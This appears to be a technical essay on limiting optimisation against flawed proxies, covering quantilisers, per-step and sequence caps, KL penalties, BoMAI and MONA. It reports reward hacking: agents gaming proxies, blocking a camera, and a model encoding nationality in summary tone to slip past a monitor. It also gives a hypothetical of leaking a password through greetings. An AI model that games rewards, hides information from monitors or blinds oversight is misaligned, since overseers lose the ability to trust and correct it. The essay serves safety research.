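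Carey used recordings of people playing as the baseline, with 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked the recordings by the proxy, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network to imitate those. Carey compared the quantiliser with a network that imitated all the recordings and a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

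The maximisers gamed the proxy in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers got better true scores than the maximisers in every environment, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, though larger values of *q* brought little improvement. In the other two environments, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract reports that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is more favourable than what the results section shows.

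The results also don't match the theory. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the hidden reward was never positive, but the quantiliser did best in Hopper. Carey's two possible explanations are that the quantilisers had only samples from the baseline and that the trained network only approximated the ideal quantiliser. There were also few samples to train on, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games (own calculation). A network trained on four games may do things that no player in the baseline would do, and nothing in its training enforces the ratio cap.

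### Newer evidence from best-of-N

More recent experiments test best-of-*N* and softer variants of it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start as selection gets stronger. When quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the "hacking threshold". Beyond it, stronger selection distorts the output without improving its true quality. For the delivery firm, the threshold is *q* = 0.1.

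The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples, with Poisson mean μ, and keeps the best. This method closely approximates the best possible trade-off between score and average divergence from the baseline. It also satisfies a ratio cap of μ + 1, which is the average number of samples (own calculation).

*Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests selection in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. As *N*, the number of candidate actions, grew, the winning action more often had a predicted score that was too high. With *N* fixed at 75, the paper compared taking the top score with soft selection, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates. When the dynamics were under-responsive, soft selection raised the share of tasks completed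 safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. In the opposite setting, safe completions rose from 47.8% to 52.2% and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%.

Both selection rules pick one of 75 samples, so both obey the same ratio cap of 75. The difference in violations therefore comes from how heavily each rule relies on the highest score, and the cap doesn't measure that reliance. A cap limits only the worst case, so two systems under the same cap can do quite different amounts of harm.

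*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a different method, which it calls pessimism. It trains a second network to predict internal features of the scoring model, and marks down answers on which this network predicts badly, because they are probably unlike those the scoring model handles well. A moderately strong mix of the two signals worked better than either alone for most values of *N*, and it resisted reward hacking better than both softmax selection and Best-of-Poisson. A quantiliser, by contrast, does not distinguish a familiar action from a strange one if their scores and baseline probabilities match. However, pessimism depends on the second network predicting badly on strange answers, whereas the ratio cap does not require detecting them.

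### When the whole top fraction is harmful

A limit on how much harm can grow doesn't make the selected actions safe. At *q* = 0.01, the delivery system skips the brake check every time without breaking its cap. It draws only from the top 1%, and the harmful action fills all of it.

The three answers described by Gans show how soon this can happen. The hack had a baseline probability of 2% and the highest score. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 gives the hack 4% of the time and the best answer otherwise. Its average acceptability is 0.88, compared with 0.743 for the unoptimised model. With *q* = 0.1 the average falls to 0.80. Below about *q* = 0.064 the quantiliser does worse than the unoptimised model, and at *q* = 0.02 it always gives the hack (own calculation).

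A large *q* avoids this, but the quantiliser can then draw many mediocre actions. At *q* = 0.5, the delivery system just groups nearby stops in 40% of its rounds.

For some proxies, no setting of *q* works well, because the only way to score highly is to do harm, so any optimisation makes things worse. Suppose every action saving more than £10 did twice as much damage as it saved. The dispatchers would then lose an average of £4.30 a round, and a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 would lose £33.

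*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes a case like this exactly, for a system with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.3085 before optimisation. With one faulty proxy, an optimiser that could reshape the probabilities freely raised the true reward to about 0.666, but harder optimisation brought it down to 0.398. With a second faulty proxy, the true reward fell as *N* grew in best-of-*N*, and it also fell as the flexible optimiser optimised harder. Even an optimiser restricted to a bounded set of changes reached a true reward of only about 0.042, with a proxy score of 0.870. The error was so close to ordinary behaviour that a tight restriction didn't exclude it.

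Selecting actions by score, as the grid-world agent did, instead of by rank changes which of these failures is more likely. If the delivery system accepted any action that saved at least 80% as much as the best one, only skipping the brake check would qualify. Such a rule rarely selects mediocre actions, but one action with an inflated score can disqualify all the others.

Designers can reduce the danger by limiting the proxy to a level that a safe action can reach. If savings above £30 earned no extra credit, the new road and the skipped brake check would tie. A quantiliser that broke ties in proportion to the baseline would then skip the check 10% of the time at *q* = 0.1, and no more often at *q* = 0.01. The standard definition, however, allows tied actions to be ranked in any order, so the skipped check could come first. The firm would also give up all savings above £30, and someone would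 have to know that a safe way to save £30 exists.

### Setting q without knowing where harm begins

To set *q* from the basic guarantee, designers need to know how much hidden cost the baseline has and how much they can accept. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* objects that designers know neither. If they could see the hidden cost, they would add it to the proxy.

A wrong guess about *k* can be expensive. The delivery firm is guaranteed at least its average saving minus *k*/*q*. With the correct *k* of £1.20, this guarantee is highest at *q* = 0.1, where it is £21. If the firm believes that *k* is only £0.12, *q* = 0.01 will seem best, with an apparent guarantee of £48, but the firm will actually lose £40 a round.

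Trial and error may not reveal the mistake in time. The £100 hidden cost of skipping a brake check could come from a one in 10,000 chance of a £1 million crash. At *q* = 0.1 the firm would then expect one such crash in 100,000 rounds, and every reduction in *q* would look like a pure gain. A commenter on Gillen's post worries that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimise slightly more, and may notice the threshold only after crossing it. Gillen replies that a *q* derived from theory should be less tempting to adjust than one set by hand.

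His derivation starts from the proxy's reliability. The system has a model that gives, for each policy, a probability distribution over that policy's true value. Designers test this model on ordinary policies whose true value they can judge, keeping the test cases separate from the training data. The test gives an upper limit, called a generalisation bound, on the model's average error under the baseline. With a small adjustment to Gillen's measure, the error can be treated as a non-negative cost, so the 1/*q* argument applies and the average error under a quantiliser is at most 1/*q* times the tested limit.

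The system then considers every set of true values consistent with this limit and chooses the probabilities with the best worst-case result. This calculation also determines how much to optimise, which increases as the proxy gets more reliable. The answer is often exactly a quantiliser, but sometimes it also leaves out some of the options that score highest on the proxy. Taylor had already shown that the answer is always a quantiliser when error is measured more simply, as the average distance between the proxy and the true value.

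That simpler version makes the price visible. Suppose that true values and proxy scores run from 0 to 1, that the baseline's scores are spread evenly over that range, and that the average error under the baseline is at most *k*. A quantiliser's average score is 1 − *q*/2, so its guaranteed value is

1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*,

which is highest at *q* = √(2*k*). An average error of 0.005 justifies *q* = 0.1. To justify *q* = 0.01, the error has to be a hundred times smaller. If testers check cases at random and find no errors at all, they need about 600 cases to support *q* = 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 60,000 to support *q* = 0.01 (own calculation).

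Bounds derived from theory can be much looser than bounds from testing. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a handwritten-digit classifier to about 16%, when the true rate is an estimated 1.8%. In the formula above, these error rates would give *q* values of about 0.57 and 0.19 (own calculation), so the looser bound would make the system about three times as cautious as necessary. The extra caution is safe, but it reduces performance and adds to the temptation the commenter described.

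The proposal measures hidden harm instead of guessing at it, which is an improvement. But testers must be able to judge the true value of each test case, including harms that appear late, and the test cases must come from the same baseline the quantiliser uses. Another commenter asks about plans made of many individually likely actions, since such a plan may be very unlikely as a whole.

### What a quantiliser would add to Goldilocks' law

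Marklund and colleagues give a reason to limit a very capable agent instead of perfecting its proxy. They estimate how much information about the designers' preferences a proxy would need before an unrestricted agent could pursue it safely. The proxy has to identify a safe outcome and, because the agent may be unable to reach it, a long list of alternatives. For the coding agent that runs an electricity grid, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version relaxes this assumption by letting outcomes within a group share a value, and they argue that the amount of information needed can still be enormous.

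Goldilocks' law establishes that some limit beats the baseline but leaves the strength of that limit open. A quantiliser would add a definite floor on the average true value. In the law's model, true values run from −1 to 1, and catastrophe means an average below some threshold. Suppose the baseline averages 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. The baseline then falls short of the maximum by 0.1 on average, and a quantiliser with *q* = 0.2 falls short by at most five times as much, so its average is at least 0.5 and it avoids catastrophe. Any larger *q* is also safe, however capable the agent is and however bad its proxy (own calculation).

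The floor is below the baseline's average, so it guarantees only that the agent won't be catastrophic, not that it will be useful. Maintaining the floor also requires *q* to rise quickly as the baseline gets worse. If the baseline averaged 0.6, *q* would have to be at least 0.8, which leaves almost no room to optimise.

The baseline in their theorem is a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designers' preferences. In their account, such policies are harmless mainly because they achieve so little. They want capable systems to produce things that people don't know how to produce, such as a cure for cancer. If a baseline would find that cure once in a billion tries, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.2 would find it at most five times in a billion.

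## Many ordinary steps in a row: caps that restart

The limit of five in a billion on finding a cure applies to a quantiliser that makes a single draw from a list of complete plans. Most useful systems work in steps, as when a coding agent writes a line, reads the result and writes another. The obvious way to restrain such a system is to cap each step, because designers can estimate how often a person would take a particular next step but can rarely estimate how often they would carry out a particular complete plan. Under a cap on each step, a system can do every time what its baseline would do once in a billion attempts.

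### Thirty greetings

A company has a system write its daily bulletin. The staff who used to write it opened with "Hello" on half the days and "Good morning" on the other half, in no particular order, and their habits are the baseline. The proxy is the number of readers the company's website has recorded after 30 days. The website's master password is a string of 30 binary digits, and the site locks for good after one wrong attempt. A fraudster who reads the bulletin would use the password to steal £1 million, and would inflate the reader count in return. The system can give him the password by opening each day's bulletin with "Hello" for a 0 and "Good morning" for a 1.

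The staff would produce this exact sequence of greetings once in 1,073,741,824 months. Suppose instead that a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 chooses each greeting. Each of the two options has half of the baseline probability, so the quantiliser always uses the one that ranks higher. If it ranks the greetings by their expected effect on the final reader count, the greeting that gives the next digit of the password ranks first each day. After 30 days the fraudster has the whole password, and the system has obeyed a ratio cap of 2 in every choice.

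The example depends on greetings that never look wrong to anyone. A cap on each step compares the system's action with what the trusted source would do in the same position, and people act differently when a position looks dangerous. Suppose a reservoir's usual operators hold back water on half of ordinary days, but on only 1 in 1,000 of the days when the reservoir is nearly full. A ratio cap of 2 then lets a system hold back water on a nearly full day with a probability of at most 0.2%. The cap on each step is therefore a reasonable defence against dangers that the trusted source would notice in time.

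The quantiliser can make any step certain if its baseline probability is at least *q*. With *q* = 0.1, the system can complete with certainty a chain of nine steps that the source would each take one time in ten, though the source would complete the whole chain only one time in a billion. Rarer steps are still hard to chain together. With the same *q*, the delivery system skips the brake check in 10% of rounds, compared with the dispatchers' 1%, so its chance of skipping it 30 times in a row is 1 in 10³⁰ (own calculation).

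### Ratios multiply and divergences add

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given what came before. If a ratio cap of *k* applies at each of *n* steps, then

*p*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ≤ *k*ⁿ · *b*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ).

A cap of 2 on each greeting is therefore a cap of about a billion on the month, and the guarantee about hidden cost weakens by the same factor. The staff would leak the password so rarely that the theft would cost an average of about a tenth of a penny a month. The capped system is guaranteed only to keep that average to no more than £1 million (own calculation).

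The KL divergence of the whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the positions the system reaches. Each quantilised greeting adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the month comes to 20.8 nats. This is the natural logarithm of the roughly one billion you get by multiplying the factors of 2, so the growth is the same, but the smaller number makes it easier to overlook.

| Steps | Cap on the sequence, *k* = 2 | Cap on the sequence, *k* = 1.1 | KL divergence at *k* = 2 |
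|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.69 nats |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.6 | 6.9 nats |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 17.4 | 20.8 nats |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 13,800 | 69.3 nats |

Tightening the cap on each step only delays the problem. With *k* = 1.1 a single step can hardly differ from the baseline, but the cap on the sequence still passes a billion after 218 steps (own calculation). A fixed budget for the whole sequence doesn't grow like this, but it won't necessarily spread the deviation more thinly as the sequence gets longer. In the later case of the language-model teacher, longer dialogues did not dilute the deviation. Separate caps on 30 different agents can multiply in the same way as caps on the steps of one system.

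### What connects one episode to the next

If each bulletin were a separate episode with its own reader count, a leak that raised readership only on day 30 would add nothing to the counts for the first 29 days. But this separation works only if nothing important passes from one episode to the next.

A system that keeps notes can resume a plan where it left off. Deleting the notes may not help, because a system that can read a calendar can send the twelfth digit on the twelfth day. The effects of earlier steps also last outside the system. The fraudster writes down each greeting, and a safety threshold that the coding agent on the electricity grid loosens today will still be loose tomorrow. The agent can then loosen it a little more, from a setting that has begun to look normal.

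Episodes can also be connected by a repeated error in their scores, even if the system has no memory and never plans beyond the current episode. Suppose a firm has a system buy or sell one lot of a share each day. Its traders buy and sell equally often, so their trades roughly cancel out. The proxy overrates buying every day, so with *q* = 0.5 the system always buys and ends the month with 30 lots. If a holding of 20 lots is enough to bankrupt the firm when the price falls, the traders would end a month with at least that many about once in 6,200 months, whereas the system would do so every month (own calculation).

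### When restarting is harmless

Taylor analysed a case in which a quantiliser can safely start afresh each time. It is a sequence of independent games, meaning that what happens in one game has no effect on the others, and both the scores and the hidden costs add up over the games. If *c*ᵢ is the hidden cost of game *i*, the ordinary guarantee holds for each game separately, and adding the games together gives

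average total cost ≤ (1/*q*) · (sum of the baseline's average costs *c*ᵢ).

The factor is still 1/*q*, however many games there are. Over 30 independent delivery rounds, the dispatchers' total hidden cost averages £36, so the limit for a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 is £360, and its average is £300. Over 3,000 rounds all three figures are a hundred times larger, so the quantiliser still costs no more than ten times as much as the dispatchers.

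The leak breaks the assumption that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. After 10 days, the fraudster's one guess at the password has about a one in a million chance of being right. After 20 days the chance is one in 1,024, and after 30 it is certain. Nearly all the harm comes from the last few greetings, though they reveal no more of the password than the first few.

Many real tasks fall between these two examples. Suppose a van crashes only if the firm skips its brake check on two particular rounds. The dispatchers would skip both one time in 10,000, and the quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 one time in 100, a hundredfold increase. In general, if the baseline's choices don't depend on earlier steps and each possible harm depends on at most *m* of them, the total hidden harm grows by a factor of at most *k*ᵐ, even if the task has thousands of steps (own calculation). Restarting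 is therefore fairly safe if mistakes rarely combine. Designers need some idea of how many ordinary steps a disaster would take, which requires less knowledge than listing the disasters but is still hard to work out.

### One cap for the whole plan

The most direct repair is to apply one cap to the whole sequence. With *q* = 0.5 for the month, the exact sequence that leaks the password could have a probability of at most about one in 537 million, twice its probability under the staff. But the system would have only one bit of selection to use over all 30 steps, because choosing the top half of all possible sequences halves the options once.

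Suppose that each of 30 steps has a better and a worse option, and that the trusted source takes the better one half the time. One particular sequence of options is harmful. The table compares several caps in this example (own calculation).

| Cap | Better options taken, out of 30 | Highest chance of the harmful sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None needed: copy the source | 15 | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| *q* = 1/2 on the whole sequence | 17.2 | 1 in 537 million |
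| *q* = 1/1,024 on the whole sequence | 23.9 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| Running total of 10 bits | 20 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| *q* = 1/2 on each step | 30 | certain |

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and the second row is an example. A looser cap that allows ten bits of selection over the whole sequence does much better. The system takes about 24 of the 30 better options, and the harmful sequence is still very unlikely.

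The advantage shrinks as the task gets longer. Over 3,000 such steps, the same ten bits would raise the share of better options from 50% to only about 53% (own calculation). Designers could loosen the cap further, but that would raise the guaranteed limit on hidden cost in proportion.

A cap on the whole sequence is also hard to apply. The system has to rank complete plans before it takes the first step, and if other people respond along the way, each plan has to specify what the system would do after every possible response. A developer with a simulator could draw 1,024 complete runs from the baseline and keep the best, but outside a simulator nobody can repeat the same month 1,024 times and undo the rejected runs.

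The running total in the table avoids that difficulty. At each step, the system divides the probability it gave its choice by the probability the baseline gave it. Once the product of these ratios reaches 1,024, the system must copy the baseline. This requires only the probability of each next step. But the system reaches this ten-bit limit after the first ten steps and copies the baseline for the remaining 20, so it takes four fewer of the better options. A system that could identify which steps mattered most would lose less.

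### A limit on time spent in each state

A cap on complete sequences is stricter than necessary if the harm comes from the situations a system gets into, regardless of how it got there. Quantilal control generalises the quantiliser to this case. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system is always in one of a finite number of states, each action leads to a new state with known probabilities, and each state gives a reward. Each state also has a hidden penalty of zero or more. Designers know only the average penalty under a reference policy, the trusted way of acting used as the baseline.

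Write *z*(*s*) for the share of time that the system spends in state *s*, and *z*₀(*s*) for the reference policy's share. If future rewards count for less than present ones, later time counts for less in these shares too. Taylor's worst-case argument then applies to time spent in states instead of single actions, so the quantilal policy maximises

average reward − η · max over *s* of ( *z*(*s*) / *z*₀(*s*) ),

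where η is the average hidden penalty under the reference policy. Ordinary steps no longer hide anything, because the formula measures where they lead.

For example, suppose a machine's usual operators let it overheat 1% of the time. It earns 1 per hour normally and 3 when overheated, and a system can keep it in either state indefinitely. Keeping it overheated all the time multiplies that state's share by 100, so if η is 0.01, the hidden penalty could be as high as 1 per hour, which leaves a guaranteed 2. That beats the 1.01 guaranteed by copying the operators, so the system keeps the machine overheated. If η is 0.05, constant overheating could lose 2 per hour, and copying the operators is best. The best choice changes at η = 0.02 (own calculation). As with the quantiliser, modestly underestimating the baseline's hidden penalty can lead the system to act recklessly instead of cautiously.

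Linear programming, a standard method for optimisation problems with linear constraints, can compute the policy in time polynomial in the size of the model. If each later step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the policy needs to depend only on the current state. But it may have to choose actions at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never has to do.

These results assume that each state has its own penalty and that the penalties add up over time. The leaked password fits this assumption only if the state includes all the greetings so far. That makes 2,147,483,647 states over 30 days, counting the empty one at the start (own calculation), and an algorithm that is polynomial in this number is of little practical use. If the designers leave out the history to keep the model small, the formula can't distinguish a leak from an ordinary month. They therefore need to know in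 advance which parts of the history matter.

### Ending the episode at the door

A different kind of repair lets each episode start afresh but removes any incentive to plan beyond the episode's end. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe one such design, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence). The system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of zero.

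The system maximises only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all its rewards for that episode. A plan to gain power outside the room would therefore earn it no extra reward. With ten steps left, it would lose up to ten points by persuading the operator to open the door (own calculation).

Within an episode, BoMAI looks for the highest reward it can get, however strange the actions required, so it isn't an improbability cap. It learns partly from a second person, a mentor, who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. These episodes become rarer as the system has less to learn from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be, if its initial hypotheses include the true ones about the world and the mentor.

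The safety result requires both the sealed room and a system that believes its rewards are final. The system might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored in memory, and it could then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later changed that number. Both beliefs would fit the evidence if nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

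Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict an episode. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than tracking the room alone. If that is true of all sufficiently accurate dangerous hypotheses, a strong enough penalty makes it very likely that the system will eventually settle on harmless ones. Their evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with environment size.

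The word "eventually" is a weakness, because the theorem doesn't give the number of episodes needed. The algorithm also needs far more computation than any computer can provide, since it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. And an operator who asks for a solution may get one that is convincing but wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable, because people can discover the mistake and try again with a better-informed team. That is a fair reply for a faulty proof, but less so for a faulty drug or a design that people build before anyone finds the error.

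### Approval given in advance

A sealed room excludes most of the work that people want agents to do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the agent in its ordinary environment and change how developers train it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to increase the sum of its present and future rewards, so it reinforces an early step that makes a later reward easier to get. MONA reinforces each step only for its own reward, plus an approval score for how useful the step seems likely to be:

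score for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer can look far ahead, but must judge each step without seeing its results. An agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as each step makes sense to the overseer.

MONA is designed to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. The greetings that spell out a password are an example. Under MONA, "Hello" gets no extra credit for standing for the right digit unless the overseer sees some benefit in it. The paper proves that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards.

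The experiments gave both methods the same rewards, so they differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier steps. In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of those tests it passed. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its programs scored well on them and badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the thorough tests.

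The second experiment is closer to the bulletin. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, but whether their income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that passed on the nationality could therefore score higher than an honest one.

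With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One summary praised the very low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. Another described an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income" and needing careful consideration. Each phrase is ordinary, and the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both ordinary training and MONA. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The MONA agent scored roughly as well as an agent can without using nationality. Each method had five training runs.

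The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained agent still hid the information in the tone. They think this happened because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The monitor may therefore have had little to do with the secrecy. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that monitoring drives agents to hide things, though it is still good evidence that training can turn ordinary phrasing into a code.

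The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push both in. Getting the second box in raised the total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps (own calculation). An agent trained with MONA didn't learn to block the camera, whereas agents trained to look further ahead did. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval scores. The agent then needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, it did well without blocking the camera when it looked some intermediate distance ahead.

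### What the overseer must not see

MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers froze a copy of the decision-making model, let it decide on each summary, and used the result as the approval score. The agent soon learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone again, because the frozen model responded to it. The agent was now coordinating with this separate model rather than with its own later step.

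Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who uses a prediction market to judge the summaries. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why it will do well. Approval is safest when the overseer considers only whether the step would help them finish the task personally, but that excludes any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. The main experiments used an intermediate approach, in which the overseer predicts how useful a step is, assuming that the agent will continue.

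This limits how good the agent can become. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve the move in advance would probably have rejected it. The researchers argue that MONA can still exceed human performance, because people can recognise many good steps that they wouldn't have thought of. In early 2025 they judged MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

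MONA also does nothing to prevent a harmful action that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could have written a program that contained the expected answers to its tests. Shorter steps leave less room for such tricks, but a very capable system may be able to do serious damage in a step that looks short to its designers. MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that has acquired its own goals in some other way could still pursue them over many steps.

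A ratio cap on each step could limit the damage from single steps. Suppose the overseer would wrongly approve 1% of the steps that a trusted source takes. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 that ranks steps by reward and approval picks a wrongly approved step at most 10% of the time. Over 30 steps, the chance that it picks at least one could still reach about 96% (own calculation). If each mistake does limited harm and the harms add up, Taylor's guarantee applies and the total is at most ten times the source's. If one wrongly approved step makes the next easier to approve, the per-step factors multiply again.

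## A cap on average divergence, and the rare disasters it lets through

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning seldom use a ratio cap. When they limit a model's drift at all, they usually penalise its KL divergence from the model they started with. This penalty is easy to compute and often makes training more stable. But KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare event becomes millions of times more likely.

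### How the penalty works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, often the one from the previous stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Training software commonly estimates the penalty for each token as

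β · ( ln π(token) − ln π₀(token) ),

while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. With β at 0.1, a token that has become ten times likelier costs 0.23 points. Over a whole answer these costs add up to β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become. Making a one-in-a-billion answer certain therefore costs about 2.1 points, and a large enough error in the score will pay for that (own calculation).

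The best policy under this objective follows Gans's formula, with β as the constant, so it multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to errors too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are bad, with a true value of −1 instead of 0, and an automated judge's only mistake is to give them +1. The judge's mean squared error on ordinary output is only 0.004, but at a β of 0.07 the best policy gives a bad answer 99.9% of the time (own calculation).

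A penalty discourages divergence without capping it. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. The penalty then works much like a KL budget.

### The highest chance a budget allows

Suppose a disaster has a baseline probability of *b*, and an agent wants to raise it to *p* at the lowest possible divergence. The cheapest way is to multiply the probability of every outcome that counts as the disaster by the same factor, *p*/*b*, and every other outcome by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*). Any less even change would add divergence without making the disaster likelier. Under a KL budget of *K*, the highest possible *p* is therefore the largest one that satisfies

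*p* · ln(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) · ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)) ≤ *K*.

When *b* is tiny and *K* is modest, *p* is roughly *K*/ln(1/*b*), or slightly more. The table gives the exact limits for an event with a baseline chance of one in a billion, next to the limits under a ratio cap of e^*K* (own calculation).

| *K* | Highest chance under a KL budget of *K* nats | Highest chance under a ratio cap of e^*K* |
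|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 10 | 52% | 0.002% |
| 20 | 97% | 49% |

Any agent that obeys the ratio cap also stays within the KL budget, but the reverse is not true. At 1 nat, the KL budget lets the disaster become 59 million times more likely, because the logarithm of 59 million is only 17.9 and it counts towards the average only in the 5.9% of cases where the disaster happens. A budget of 20 nats and the matching ratio cap both give almost no protection.

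A safer baseline helps little. If the disaster's baseline chance were one in a trillion, a budget of 1 nat would still let the optimiser raise it to 4.3% (own calculation). *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) reports a similar effect in the statistics of extreme events. As events become more extreme, their worst-case probability among all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of a reference falls much more slowly than their probability under the reference itself.

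Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, claim that a KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if their baseline probability *b* is very low. This claim is too strong unless the divergence is tiny compared with ln(1/*b*). To keep an event with a baseline probability of one in a billion below one in a million, the cap on divergence would have to be about 0.000006 nats (own calculation), which leaves almost no room to optimise.

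The length over which the divergence is averaged also matters. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, averages it over the tokens in an answer. An average of 0.02 nats per token over 1,000 tokens adds up to 20 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-billion answer almost certain (own calculation).

### When extreme errors are not rare enough

A KL budget limits how often a rare event can happen, but not how much proxy score the agent can gain from it. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. Whether a KL budget limits the gain from errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

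A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than every exponential curve e^(−*ax*), however small *a* is. For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³, for *x* above 1. Errors above 10 then have a chance of one in 1,000, and errors above 20 one in 8,000. If the chance were e^(−*x*) instead, the figures would be one in 22,000 and one in 485 million. This exponential tail counts as light, and a normal distribution's tail is lighter still.

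Kwa and colleagues prove that if the baseline's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target and any limit, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL divergence from the baseline below the limit. They pick a high threshold *t* and raise the chance of a score above *t* to *c*/*t*, where *c* is the desired gain. Since each of these scores exceeds *t*, the average rises by about *c* or more. The divergence is at most about (*c*/*t*) · ln(1/*b*), where *b* is the baseline chance of exceeding *t*. With a heavy tail, ln(1/*b*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* rises.

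The table gives the cost of raising the average error by at least about 10 points (own calculation).

| Threshold *t* | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail 1/*x*³ | KL divergence, light tail e^(−*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, errors above a million become ten trillion times more likely with an average divergence of 0.0003 nats. A ratio cap would prevent this. The average error under the baseline is 1.5, so a cap of 2.72 would keep the optimiser's average error to at most 4.1, whatever the shape of the tail.

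If the true value has a light tail, a tiny divergence can hardly change its average, so the policy's proxy score can be enormous while its true value is no better than the baseline's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation achieved nothing. If harm is heavy-tailed, the same theorem applies to harm, and a policy with negligible divergence can do unlimited harm on average.

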